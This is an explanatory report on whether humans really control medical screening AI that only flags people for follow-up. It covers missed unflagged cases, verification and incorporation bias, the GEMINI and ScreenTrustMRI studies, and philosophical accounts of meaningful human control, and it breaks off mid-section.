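# Human oversight of medical screening AI that only recommends follow-up

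## What does an AI that only recommends follow-up decide?

Medical screening means testing people without recognised symptoms to find those who need a diagnostic examination. AI systems now do part of that work by analysing an image, a signal such as a heart tracing, or a person's answers to a questionnaire. The system either flags the person, meaning that they should see a specialist or have a further test, or indicates that they need neither. Doctors then examine the flagged person and make any diagnosis by standard clinical methods, so it seems that the AI only recommends and humans stay in control.

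That is a fair account of what happens to flagged people, but most people screened get no flag, and in many arrangements no clinician examines them afterwards. In those arrangements, the AI effectively decides that they get no follow-up, at least until the next screening round or their first symptom.

### Screening and diagnosis

The division of labour is older than AI. In 1969 Ayers, Hochberg and Caceres, in *Automated Multiphasic Health Testing*, described a clinic that the city of Milwaukee ran for residents aged 40 and over. The clinic tested visitors for diabetes, glaucoma, high blood pressure and several other conditions, then sent the findings to each person's own physician, who scheduled confirmatory tests and treatment where necessary. Ayers and his co-authors thought that confirmatory tests did not belong in a screening clinic.

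Policy-makers still use the screening criteria in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, the World Health Organization (WHO) monograph by Wilson and Jungner (1968). The monograph uses the definition of screening that the US Commission on Chronic Illness framed at a conference in 1951. It defines screening as "the presumptive identification of unrecognized disease or defect" by tests, including questionnaires, that staff can apply rapidly. A screening test "is not intended to be diagnostic", and people with positive or suspicious findings must go to their physicians, but the definition contains no rule for anyone else.

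Screening and diagnosis differ in the person's risk, according to AFMC's *Chapter 9 Screening*, part of a Canadian primer on public health. Someone who comes for screening has no symptoms and apparently average risk, while someone who comes for diagnosis has symptoms or signs that raise it. The same photograph of a retina can therefore serve either purpose. The tests usually differ as well. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that clinicians treat a diagnostic test as definitive, whereas a screening test is cheaper, quicker, less invasive and known to be imperfect. The reference standard, such as a biopsy for cancer, is the best accepted method of establishing whether a disease is present.

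Suppose a 55-year-old woman has diabetes and sees perfectly well. Diabetes can damage her retinas and cause some loss of sight, so she should have her eyes checked every year. *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) reports that fewer than 15% of people with diabetes get that annual check, mainly because eye specialists are few and appointments are expensive and inconvenient. As a substitute, her local clinic has a nurse photograph her retinas, and software analyses the pictures while she waits.

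If the software flags a patient, the clinic refers her to an eye specialist. The specialist examines her eyes, orders any further tests the reference standard requires, and decides whether she has the disease. If she has it, she is treated or monitored. If she does not, the specialist has corrected a false alarm. If the software does not flag her, the clinic tells her the result and invites her back after a set interval.

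WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) lays out much the same sequence for cancer programmes. In its diagram, the programme finds false positives (flagged people without the disease) patient by patient at the diagnosis step, but finds false negatives (unflagged people who have it) only at the last step, when it collects and analyses its outcomes.

### Four roles, and who looks at the case

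How much human attention an unflagged person gets depends on where the AI sits. There are four common positions.

| Role of the AI | Who sees a flagged case | Who sees an unflagged case |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the patient directly | A clinician, if the patient makes an appointment | The patient alone |
| Advises a non-specialist who refers | The non-specialist at the test, a specialist later | The non-specialist, at the test |
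| Sorts or second-reads examinations for specialists | One or more specialists at the reading, then the clinicians who do the diagnostic tests | At least one specialist, at the reading |
| Autonomous rule-out | A specialist at the reading, then the clinicians who do the diagnostic tests | Nobody |

A phone app that analyses a photograph of a mole would be an example of direct advice. The user decides what to do after seeing the result. The UK government guidance *NHS and commercial health screening tests* warns that people with a false negative may ignore later signs because they believe everything must be fine. The warning is about screening tests in general, but it fits direct advice best because no professional is present to explain the result's limits.

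The AI that screened the woman with diabetes had the second role. US clinics use one such device, IDx-DR, mainly at the point of care. Dai and Singh write that it can diagnose diabetic retinopathy autonomously, but its positive result works as a flag in the pathway, since a specialist still sees the patient. Patients with a negative result are not referred to an eye specialist unless the nurse or family doctor in the room refers them anyway, for instance because they mention blurred vision. Few of these nurses and doctors, though, could check the software's reading of the retina.

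Breast screening supplies most examples of the third role. Organised programmes in Europe generally use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and disagreements usually go to consensus or arbitration. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* discusses replacing one of the two radiologists in the Norwegian programme with AI, for all or some examinations. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tested two versions of this. In one, the AI's result counts as the second reading whenever it matches the first radiologist's opinion. In the other, it counts only when both are against recall (calling the woman back for diagnostic tests). Any disagreement goes to a second radiologist. In both versions a radiologist reads every mammogram, but if that radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer, the woman doesn't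 get the second radiologist's reading she would have had under double reading.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes triage in which the AI result determines how many humans, "if any", will read an examination. When no human reads it, sorting becomes the fourth role, autonomous rule-out, and the AI's "low risk" result stands. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images. The case for rule-out is that it would reduce this workload by removing the least suspicious images.

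### The arithmetic of 10,000 people

Suppose that 10,000 people take an AI screening test and 100 of them have the disease.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the AI flags. Suppose it is 90%, so the AI flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease and misses 10. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the AI does not flag. Suppose it is also 90%, so the AI flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy people by mistake and does not flag the other 8,910.

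| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Unflagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here it is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. The software is right about 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, yet eleven out of twelve flags are wrong because the disease is rare. The 10% error rate among 9,900 healthy people produces 990 false flags, compared with 90 correct flags among the 100 sick people. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had the disease, the same software would flag 900 people correctly and 900 by mistake, and the positive predictive value would be 50%. A person flagged in screening is therefore less likely to have the disease than a patient with symptoms who gets the same result.

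Somebody also has to choose the cut-off score at which the AI flags a person for follow-up. Ayers and colleagues noted that a test's designers can move the cut-off until it catches every diseased person, but that this burdens follow-up clinics with healthy people who need "delabeling". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lower cut-off raises sensitivity to 95% and cuts specificity to 80%. The AI would miss 5 people instead of 10, but it would flag 1,980 healthy people instead of 990. The principles that WHO draws from Wilson and Jungner include an agreed policy on which test values count as positive. The people who set that policy largely determine, before anyone is tested, how many cases the AI will miss.

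### The people without a flag

The system refers all 990 people with false alarms to a specialist. If they attend the examination, the specialist can find the mistake and overrule the AI. The examination also has drawbacks. WHO lists anxiety, pressure on diagnostic services and the complications of unnecessary procedures, such as a perforated bowel after a colonoscopy.

The 10 people whose disease the AI did not flag have no such occasion. They are among 8,920 unflagged people, about one in 900, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Their result also sounds like good news. *NHS screening explained*, the UK government's introductory guide, cautions that a low-chance result does not guarantee that a person won't develop the condition later. A person with a false negative is in a worse position, because they already have the condition. The same department's *The pros and cons of screening*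 identifies false reassurance as the harm of a false negative, and WHO adds that both physicians and patients may then disregard important symptoms.

So "the AI only recommends" is true only of the people it flags. In the example, the software recommends follow-up for 1,080 people, and a specialist decides what happens next. For the other 8,920, its output determines that no specialist will examine them in this round, unless someone has arranged otherwise. The specialist may have full authority over every diagnosis and still have no say over these people, because their cases are never sent for review.

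Two considerations soften the conclusion. First, screening usually repeats, so a slow disease missed once may show up next time. *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* (Schielen, 2025) traces this point to American criteria of the 1950s, which treated a false negative as less harmful if another screen would follow soon and the disease was neither communicable nor fast-moving. Second, it matters what would have happened without the AI. Most of the people with diabetes in Dai and Singh's account were not getting an annual eye check, so the software does not replace a specialist for them, and its flags lead some of them to see one. But where radiologists already read every mammogram, autonomous rule-out removes a human reading that the woman would otherwise have had, which makes the same miss rate harder to defend.

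### Gatekeeper or second opinion

The order of the AI test and the specialist's examination determines whether the 10 missed people had a chance of seeing a specialist. Dai and Singh compare two orders. With the AI as gatekeeper, the patient takes the AI test first and sees the specialist only if the AI flags them. With the AI as second opinion, the specialist examines the patient first and then consults the AI result. In *Comparative accuracy* (2006), Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues had already sorted new medical tests into three roles: replacement, triage and add-on. Gatekeeping is a form of triage, and a second opinion is an add-on.

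A gatekeeper pathway misses a case if the AI fails to flag it or the specialist wrongly overrules the flag. If *p* is the share of people with the disease, *a* is the AI's sensitivity and *s* is the specialist's, specialists who examined everybody would miss the disease in *p*(1 − *s*) of all patients. For a rare disease, Dai and Singh's formula for the gatekeeper pathway comes to *p*(1 − *as*). If the specialist in the invented example has a sensitivity of 95%, examining all 10,000 people would miss 5 cases. The gatekeeper pathway would miss 14.5 on average, 10 because the AI didn't flag them and 4.5 because the specialist overruled the flag. In return, the specialist would see 1,080 people instead of 10,000.

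More surprisingly, their paper also reports that a gatekeeper can reduce missed diagnoses if the AI is more sensitive than the specialist and the disease is common enough. This is because the specialist sometimes accepts the AI's correct flag over their own mistaken opinion. If the AI has 90% sensitivity and specificity and the specialist has 80% sensitivity, the disease must affect more than about 47% of patients, by their formula. Dai and Singh cite one retinal screening study in which the AI had 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity, while human graders caught only 74% of cases. With those figures, the threshold falls to about 14%, which is plausible for some high-risk groups but far above the 1% in the example. The result is also purely theoretical, and the model doesn't include a biopsy or other reference test to settle disagreements between the specialist and the software.

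Dai and Singh cite a survey of 252 eye care professionals in Australia, who tended to prefer AI as a second opinion, partly because they feared false negatives from a gatekeeping AI. Based on their own analysis, Dai and Singh also recommend the second opinion for high-risk patients. For rare diseases, changing the order alone may not help much. If the specialist in the example also has a specificity of 95%, the model again gives about 14.5 missed cases in 10,000, because the modelled specialist abandons a correct positive finding whenever the AI result contradicts it.

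A programme can block that route by letting the AI's results lead to extra recalls but never cancel one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study of UK breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a third resolved their disagreements, all without access to the AI's results. If they decided against recall but the AI result favoured it, two or three senior readers looked again. Human readers still read every examination under this rule, so it doesn't save the work that gatekeeping and rule-out are meant to save.

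## How do standard clinical tests remain the basis of the diagnosis?

If a mammogram looks suspicious, the woman has more imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy. A pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope. The procedure is the same whether a radiologist or an AI first flagged the suspicious area. Confirming or refuting these flags is the most visible use of the reference standard.

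Developers also use the reference standard, or some substitute for it, to establish the diagnoses in the cases they need to train the software and measure its accuracy. The reference standard also reveals cases the software missed, because people it did not flag will have the usual tests if they later fall ill. Breast programmes track such misses by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) also includes cancers found within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen in its definition.

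### What confirms a flag

Details vary between countries, but these are the usual pairings for six conditions.

| Condition | Usual AI input | What confirms the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Mammogram | Biopsy, which a pathologist examines |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Photograph of the retina | An eye specialist's examination through dilated pupils, with a retinal scan if the specialist suspects swelling |
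| Skin cancer | Photograph or magnified image of the skin | Biopsy or removal of the lesion, which a pathologist examines |
| Tuberculosis | Chest X-ray | A molecular test or culture that finds the bacterium, usually in sputum |
| Weak heart function | Electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) | Echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan that shows how much blood the heart pumps with each beat) |
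| Autism | Questionnaire answers or a video of the child | A specialist assessment of the child's development and behaviour against published criteria |

In most of these rows, the confirming test measures something the AI had no access to. A chest X-ray shows shadows on the lung, while a sputum culture shows whether the tuberculosis bacterium is present. An old scar that the software mistook for tuberculosis would not make the culture positive. The evidence overlaps more in eye screening, where the software and the specialist both look at the retina, although the specialist sees more of it and can order a scan. The overlap is greater still in autism, because the questionnaire and the specialist both rely on descriptions and observations of behaviour.

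### When only flagged people get the test

Verification bias is the error in accuracy estimates caused by giving the reference standard to flagged people more often than to unflagged people. Screening produces this bias almost automatically because the first test is meant to spare most people the reference standard.

The earlier example of 10,000 people, 100 of them with the disease, shows how large the error can be. The AI's true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Suppose all 1,080 flagged people get the reference standard, but only a random 10% of the 8,920 unflagged people do. On average, those 892 people include 1 of the 10 missed cases and 891 healthy people.

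| People who got the reference standard | Have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 |
| Unflagged | 1 | 891 |

A researcher who calculates accuracy from this table finds a sensitivity of 90 out of 91, or 98.9%, and a specificity of 891 out of 1,881, or 47.4%. Both figures are far from the true values. The sensitivity is too high because few unflagged people had the test, so few of the software's misses could be found. The specificity is too low because most of the healthy people the software correctly did not flag are absent from the table. If no unflagged person had the test, the apparent sensitivity would be 100% for any software that flagged at least one real case. The positive predictive value of 8.3% is still correct, since everyone with a flag had the test. A study that follows up only flagged people can therefore report how many flags were right, but not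 how many cases the software missed.

In principle, the researcher can correct this simply by multiplying the row for unflagged people by ten, since each one in the sample represents ten. This restores the 10 missed cases and 8,910 healthy people, and sensitivity and specificity both return to 90%.

The trouble is that the corrected sensitivity now rests on one expected missed case, and the sample may easily contain none, or two.

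| Missed cases in the sample | Chance of this happening | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 82% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 75% or lower |

More than a third of the time, a careful researcher who did everything right would conclude that the software misses nobody. The specificity has no such problem, because it rests on hundreds of healthy people. (How large a sample a programme needs is a question for its audit plan.)

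The correction also assumes that the 10% were chosen at random. In ordinary practice, unflagged people get a diagnostic test because they or their doctors are worried. If 5 of the 10 missed cases are among the 892 people tested for this reason, multiplying by ten gives 50 missed cases, and the corrected sensitivity falls to 64%, well below the true figure.

To avoid testing healthy people, many studies biopsy only the people the AI flags and wait to see whether cancer appears in the rest. That is often the only humane option, but biopsy and waiting don't measure quite the same thing. A slow-growing cancer that the AI missed may cause no symptoms during the waiting period, and the study then counts the AI's clear result as correct. A fast-growing cancer may begin after the screening and count as a miss, even though there was nothing to detect at the time.

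### When the experts have seen the AI's answer

A study can overstate the software's accuracy even when every participant gets the same reference standard. One cause is incorporation bias, which arises when the people who set the reference diagnosis have seen the AI's output, so that the output becomes part of the standard used to judge it.

*Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study in eastern Taiwan. Between June and December 2025, trained non-specialist staff photographed the mouths of 602 people with handheld devices. The software sorted its findings into green (nothing to act on), yellow (follow up) and red (refer to a specialist). Three oral and maxillofacial specialists then reviewed all 4,283 usable images, whatever colour the software had given them. This deals with verification bias, except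 for the 11% of images that the study excluded, mostly because they were too poor to read.

The specialists could see the AI's colours while they worked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the specialists' agreement with the AI.

The software marked 68 lesions red, and the specialists confirmed 12 of them as high-risk. They also found 4 high-risk lesions that the software had not marked red. The software had put two of these in a lower category and missed the other two. One of the four lay near the edge of the image, and another was a borderline case because of its mixed red and white appearance. The sensitivity for high-risk lesions was therefore 12 out of 16, or 75%. With so few lesions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 50.5% to 89.8%.

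These specialists plainly did not simply accept the software's results, since they rejected 56 of its 68 red flags and looked for lesions it had missed. But we can't tell from the study how many high-risk lesions they passed over because the software had marked the image green or found nothing in it, so it is safest to treat the four misses as a minimum.

The three specialists also disagreed with one another. They first judged the images separately and gave different answers on 112 lesions, which they then settled in a meeting. The overall rate of complete agreement was 97.5%, but most of the 4,283 images contained no lesion, and it is easy to agree about a healthy mouth. The 112 disagreements are a large number compared with the 355 images in which the final review found lesions.

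On the lesions where all three specialists had agreed from the start, the software raised 22 red flags, of which 10 were right, a positive predictive value of 45.5%. Including the disputed lesions, which were settled at the meeting, lowered the value to 17.6% (12 of 68), because the specialists confirmed only 2 of the 46 additional red flags. A study that excluded the disputed lesions would have reported a positive predictive value more than twice as high.

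The reported specificity of 98.6% also deserves some caution because its correct negatives are all images in which the specialists found no lesion. They do not include the lesions that the specialists graded yellow or green, which the software might more plausibly have mistaken for high-risk ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that a screening programme cannot feasibly or ethically biopsy every person or every lesion, and that a sample from one spot may misrepresent a mouth with several abnormal areas. That seems right, but it does not explain why the experts had to see the colours, and Liu and colleagues themselves call for blinded assessment in later studies.

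The 10,000-person example shows how even a modest influence from the AI on diagnoses can distort a study's results. Suppose a panel examines all 10,000 people and would diagnose everyone correctly without seeing the AI's output. Because its members can see that output, they fail to diagnose 5 of the 10 cases the AI missed, and they diagnose disease in 99 of the 990 people it falsely flagged. The study now counts 194 people as diseased, 189 of whom the AI flagged. The AI's apparent sensitivity is therefore 97.4% instead of 90%, and its apparent positive predictive value is 17.5% instead of 8.3%. Weighting cannot correct these figures, because the error is in the diagnoses.

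### When the standard is itself a judgement

Biopsy is among the firmest standards in the table of conditions, but it still depends on a pathologist's interpretation of a slide. Pathologists seldom disagree about an obvious invasive cancer, but they disagree more often about borderline changes, such as an atypical mole or abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Screening finds many such cases because it looks for disease early. Sputum tests can miss tuberculosis when the sample contains too few bacteria to detect.

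When a disease is rare, small errors in the reference standard can badly distort the apparent accuracy of the AI. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people have the disease, and that the standard detects 95% of real cases and wrongly diagnoses 1% of healthy people, which would be respectable for most tests. It would label 194 people as diseased, of whom 95 are sick and 99 are healthy. An AI that made no mistakes would flag all 100 sick people, but only 95 of the 194 whom the standard labels as diseased. Its sensitivity, measured against that standard, would be 49%.

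Testing software against expert judgement can also make it look more accurate than it is. If developers train software on the judgements of a group of experts, it may learn the group's mistakes along with its skill. If they then test it against the same experts, or others with the same training, every mistake the software shares with them counts as a correct answer. A panel that reaches a consensus by vote or discussion will probably make fewer random errors than a single expert, but consensus doesn't protect against a mistake that all its members tend to make.

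Autism is the hardest case in the table. To diagnose it, clinicians take a developmental history and observe the child, often using structured interviews and play sessions, and compare what they find with published criteria. No blood test, scan or biopsy establishes the diagnosis, and two competent teams can reach different conclusions about a child whose signs are mild or mixed.

Leaving the diagnosis to standard practice guarantees that a qualified person assesses a child flagged for autism, gathers more information than the software had, and answers for the conclusion. This safeguard is worth having, but it is weaker than the one for a woman whose mammogram is wrongly flagged. A well-placed biopsy of her breast will normally show healthy or benign tissue, however suspicious the image looked. Correcting a wrong autism flag depends entirely on the judgement of a clinician who usually knows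 why the child has come.

Whether that clinician still diagnoses independently depends partly on what "independently" means. In the invented example, a flag raises the probability of disease from 1% to 8.3%, and the clinician can properly take that into account. A problem arises when the flag and the assessment share a source. If a parent's answers to a questionnaire produced the flag, and the clinician then relies heavily on an interview with the same parent, the clinician may treat the second account as confirmation of the first and overestimate how well supported the conclusion is.

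Clinicians can record a first opinion before opening the AI's report, which at least keeps the score and its explanation out of their initial judgement. But if a clinic sees only flagged people, clinicians still know that the AI flagged every patient. To prevent this, the clinic would also have to see a random sample of unflagged people, without telling clinicians who was flagged. The same sample could be used to correct verification bias. However, this would give specialist appointments to people who probably don't need them, in services that often already have long waiting lists.

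A specialist who knows that the AI flagged a patient is probably still independent enough for treatment decisions if the confirming test adds new physical evidence. If the test adds none, a programme should not cite its specialists' agreement with the AI as proof that the AI is accurate.

### ScreenTrustMRI

Most arrangements described so far use the AI before the standard tests. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used it afterwards to look for missed cancers among women whom screening had cleared. *The Lancet* published the main results on 30 November 2026. According to Ámbito's *Cáncer de mama* (2026), an Argentine news report, two radiologists had independently read each mammogram as negative before the AI analysed it.

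The software, AISmartDensity, gives each mammogram a risk score. The trial protocol, *Image analysis with artificial intelligence to increase precision in breast cancer screening*, describes three equally weighted parts of the score: an estimate of how easily the breast tissue could hide a tumour, an estimate of the woman's underlying risk, and a check for signs of cancer. The trial's registry entry, Karolinska University Hospital's *Using AI to Select Women for Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening*, adds that the score accounts for age, so that younger and older women have MRI in roughly similar proportions. MRI finds more tumours than mammography, but it costs too much to offer to everyone.

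*AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026), a Swedish article based on Karolinska Institutet's own news release, gives the final numbers. The AI analysed normal mammograms from 59,810 women and rated 4,555 (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial. Half were offered an MRI scan on top of ordinary screening and half continued with ordinary screening alone. The researchers followed both groups for 27 months.

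The outcome they compared was "early detection failure". A woman's case counted as a failure if she had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Under the definition in the registry entry, cancers found at the first mammogram or the trial MRI do not count, whatever their size, so the measure covers only cancers found after both tests.

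| Group | Women | Early detection failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| High AI score, offered MRI | 663 | 4.8 |
| High AI score, ordinary screening only | 652 | 26.1 |
| Low AI score, ordinary screening only | Not part of the randomised comparison | Just under 3 |

*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) gives the rates for the two randomised groups. The group sizes come from the trial's 2024 interim paper, which *Forskningsrapport* (Strand, 2026) reproduces in a report to the charity that helped pay for the work. Together, the rates and group sizes imply about 17 failures in the group without MRI and about 3 in the group offered it. The relative difference is striking, but the numbers are small enough that a few cases either way would noticeably change the size of the effect.

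Only the interim results include data on false alarms. Of the 663 women assigned to MRI, 559 had the scan. Radiologists found something that needed further examination in 95 of them, and 71 went on to have a biopsy. The biopsies found 36 cancers, so about half the women who had one did not have cancer. The other 24 women were flagged but did not reach the reference standard, because doctors could not locate the suspicious area well enough to sample it. The researchers classified these results as incomplete rather than benign.

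The more relevant figure for the AI's own flag is 36 cancers among 559 scans, or 6.4%. About fifteen out of sixteen women who had an MRI because of their score got no cancer diagnosis from it. The yield was still much higher than in the Dutch DENSE trial, which used the usual method of selecting women for MRI by breast density. That trial found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 64.4 here, although the two trials were in different countries and populations.

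The confirming tests worked largely as they should. The two radiologists' readings of each scan were not fully independent of the software or of each other. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, and both could infer that the woman had a high AI score, since only women with high scores had a trial MRI. Biopsies provided a separate check, confirming cancer in 12 of the 14 scans that the radiologists had rated as highly suggestive of it.

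It is harder to say how much the women gained. MRI found 36 cancers, but the group offered it had only about 14 fewer early detection failures than the other group. Some of the remaining tumours would presumably have turned up at the next screen while still small, and others after the 27 months ended. A few might never have caused any trouble, in which case the scan led to unnecessary treatment. Gudmundsson reports that the researchers want longer follow-up to see whether earlier detection reduces deaths, and that they have not yet studied cost-effectiveness. The software has no regulatory approval for clinical use. Only about a third of the women invited agreed to join, so they may differ from the rest.

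The trial offered an extra examination to women who would otherwise have had none until their next screen, and, as in the GEMINI study, the AI could only add an examination. Most women still did not get one. If the failure rate without MRI holds for all 4,555 women with high scores, about 120 of them would have a cancer found late. If "low AI score" covers everyone else, a rate of just under 3 per 1,000 among some 55,000 women gives about 160 more late cancers. On those assumptions, more than half of the late cancers would occur among women whom both the radiologists and the AI had cleared.

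## What makes human control over a recommendation meaningful?

A specialist who can overrule every flag has control over the flagged cases. In the invented example of 10,000 people, the specialist sees only the 1,080 who were flagged, and the 10 whose disease the software missed are among the other 8,920. Whether humans control the whole screening process depends on what counts as control, and much of the careful thinking about that question began in discussions of weapons.

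### Tracking and tracing

In the 2010s, campaigners and governments argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. The phrase was widely accepted, but nobody had defined it well enough for engineers to use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a human present is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on takes part in the process without the information or options needed to steer it.

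Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to, because his decisions don't respond to those reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from one person's mind to a machine together with the people who design, approve and operate it, and arrive at two conditions, tracking and tracing.

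Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. We can check this by asking what the system would have done if the reasons or the facts had been different. For example, one program could reliably tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Screening software would have the same fault if it had learned to recognise the type of scanner that hospitals with sicker patients tend to use.

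Even sound screening software tracks some human reasons and not others. If the people who run a programme decide that missed cases are worse than they had thought, they can lower the cut-off so that the software flags more people. But if a woman tells the nurse that her sight has become blurred, the software's result stays the same, because her remark is not among its inputs. Whether this is a failure of control depends on whose reasons ought to count, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open. The reasons may come from designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as from the person operating the system. They also warn that a system can be under human control and still serve bad ends.

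Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one person meets both requirements, which results in what Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes as a responsibility gap, where no moral agent is responsible.

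The same gap could arise in screening. The developer might know that the software performs poorly on slightly blurred images, while the programme's director, who is responsible for the results, has seen only the overall accuracy figure.

People can also be responsible for an outcome because of decisions they made long before it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. In screening, people usually make the decisions that lead to a missed case, such as where to set the cut-off and the minimum image quality, months before the patient arrives.

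### What the person overseeing the system needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the individual who oversees a system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person can do this effectively only under four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can really change what the system does, or what follows from it.
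- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the risk and about which action would avert it.
- Self-control: the person can pay attention, choose freely and carry out the choice.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk and has no stronger interest in something else.

On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. Fitting intentions are separate, because a person can be fully responsible and still do the job badly on purpose.

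Examples from Sterz and colleagues show how easily an organisation can set up human oversight without the conditions that make it effective. A stop button that doesn't work gives its user only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one. Someone watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may find the work so uneventful that no normal person could stay attentive. Accountability may make people more careful, but an overseer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough.

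*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the same four conditions and adds ideas from the study of work. A satisfying job may encourage overseers to have the right intentions, but good design cannot stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

Having a meaningful choice may also affect how responsible people feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a task in which a drone crashed under human oversight. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. The experiment was not medical, and results about feelings don't show who really had control. They do suggest that people put in charge of a decision they can't affect may stop thinking of it as theirs.

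### Five requirements from medical ethics

Doctors have duties to particular patients that a factory supervisor does not have. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, build their account of control on those duties. They follow the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who saw medicine as a moral practice directed at the good of the sick person. Their five requirements, in plainer words, are these:

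- The clinician's judgement comes first. A flag, or the lack of one, does not by itself settle the diagnosis.
- Nobody forces the clinician to go along with the software, and disagreeing is as easy as agreeing.
- The clinician knows enough about the software to judge when to rely on it. For image analysis, this includes its measured performance, its known failures and the kinds of people in its training data.
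- Patients know that AI contributed to their result, and how much.
- The clinician chooses which of the available tools to use for a given patient. The hospital decides which tools to buy.

The rule about forced automation has the most immediate practical use. Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe a reading system that moves on automatically when the radiologist accepts a finding but requires a written reason when the radiologist disagrees. The radiologist is still free to disagree, but on a busy day the extra work could lead them to accept the finding. Sterz and colleagues have the same worry about compulsory reports.

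The five requirements are ethical proposals, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues leave their adequacy to later evaluation. They were writing mainly about clinicians who have a patient in front of them, which matters a good deal for screening.

### A working test

These accounts overlap enough to yield five questions that one can put to any person or body that supposedly controls a recommendation.

| Element | Question |
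|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do they know enough about the case, or the population, and about where the software fails? |
| Time | Can they give the decision proper attention? |
| Authority | May they depart from the recommendation without suffering for it? |
| Effect on the outcome | If they decide differently, does something different happen to the patient? |
| Answerability | Do they have to explain the result, and do they know that they have to? |

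Knowledge has the broadest support. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include it in tracing, Sterz and colleagues call it epistemic access, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues require it of every clinician who uses the software. The question about time comes mainly from Sterz and colleagues, who observe that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning and, in extreme cases, even to press the button. Omeljančiuk and colleagues insist most strongly on authority. The question about effect combines causal power with the counterfactual check behind tracking. Answerability comes from tracing, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that nobody can sensibly hold clinicians accountable for a recommendation they were not free to decline.

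Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, reports van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen's argument that meaningful oversight of medical AI depends on epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. These correspond closely to knowledge, time, authority and effect.

The test leaves out fitting intentions, mostly because outsiders can't easily check them, which is a weakness. Sterz and colleagues discuss a personnel manager who must correct unfair software and also invite only the best candidates to interview. A screening manager who must limit missed cases and also shorten the specialists' waiting list has a similar conflict, and could pass all five parts of the test while favouring the waiting list.

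### Four candidates for control over a referral

Four parties could plausibly claim control over a referral: the clinician who receives the flag, the specialist who diagnoses, the patient, and the programme that sets the threshold.

The woman with diabetes first meets a nurse or family doctor, who has authority over her referral and can affect what happens to her whether or not the software flags her. But few nurses or family doctors have the knowledge to check a reading of the retina, which makes their freedom to override the software less useful. If they dismissed one flag in ten more or less at random, they would turn away 108 people, 9 of whom had the disease, and missed cases would rise from 10 to 19. If they also referred 5% of unflagged people at random, they would send 446 more patients to the specialist and find, on average, half a case.

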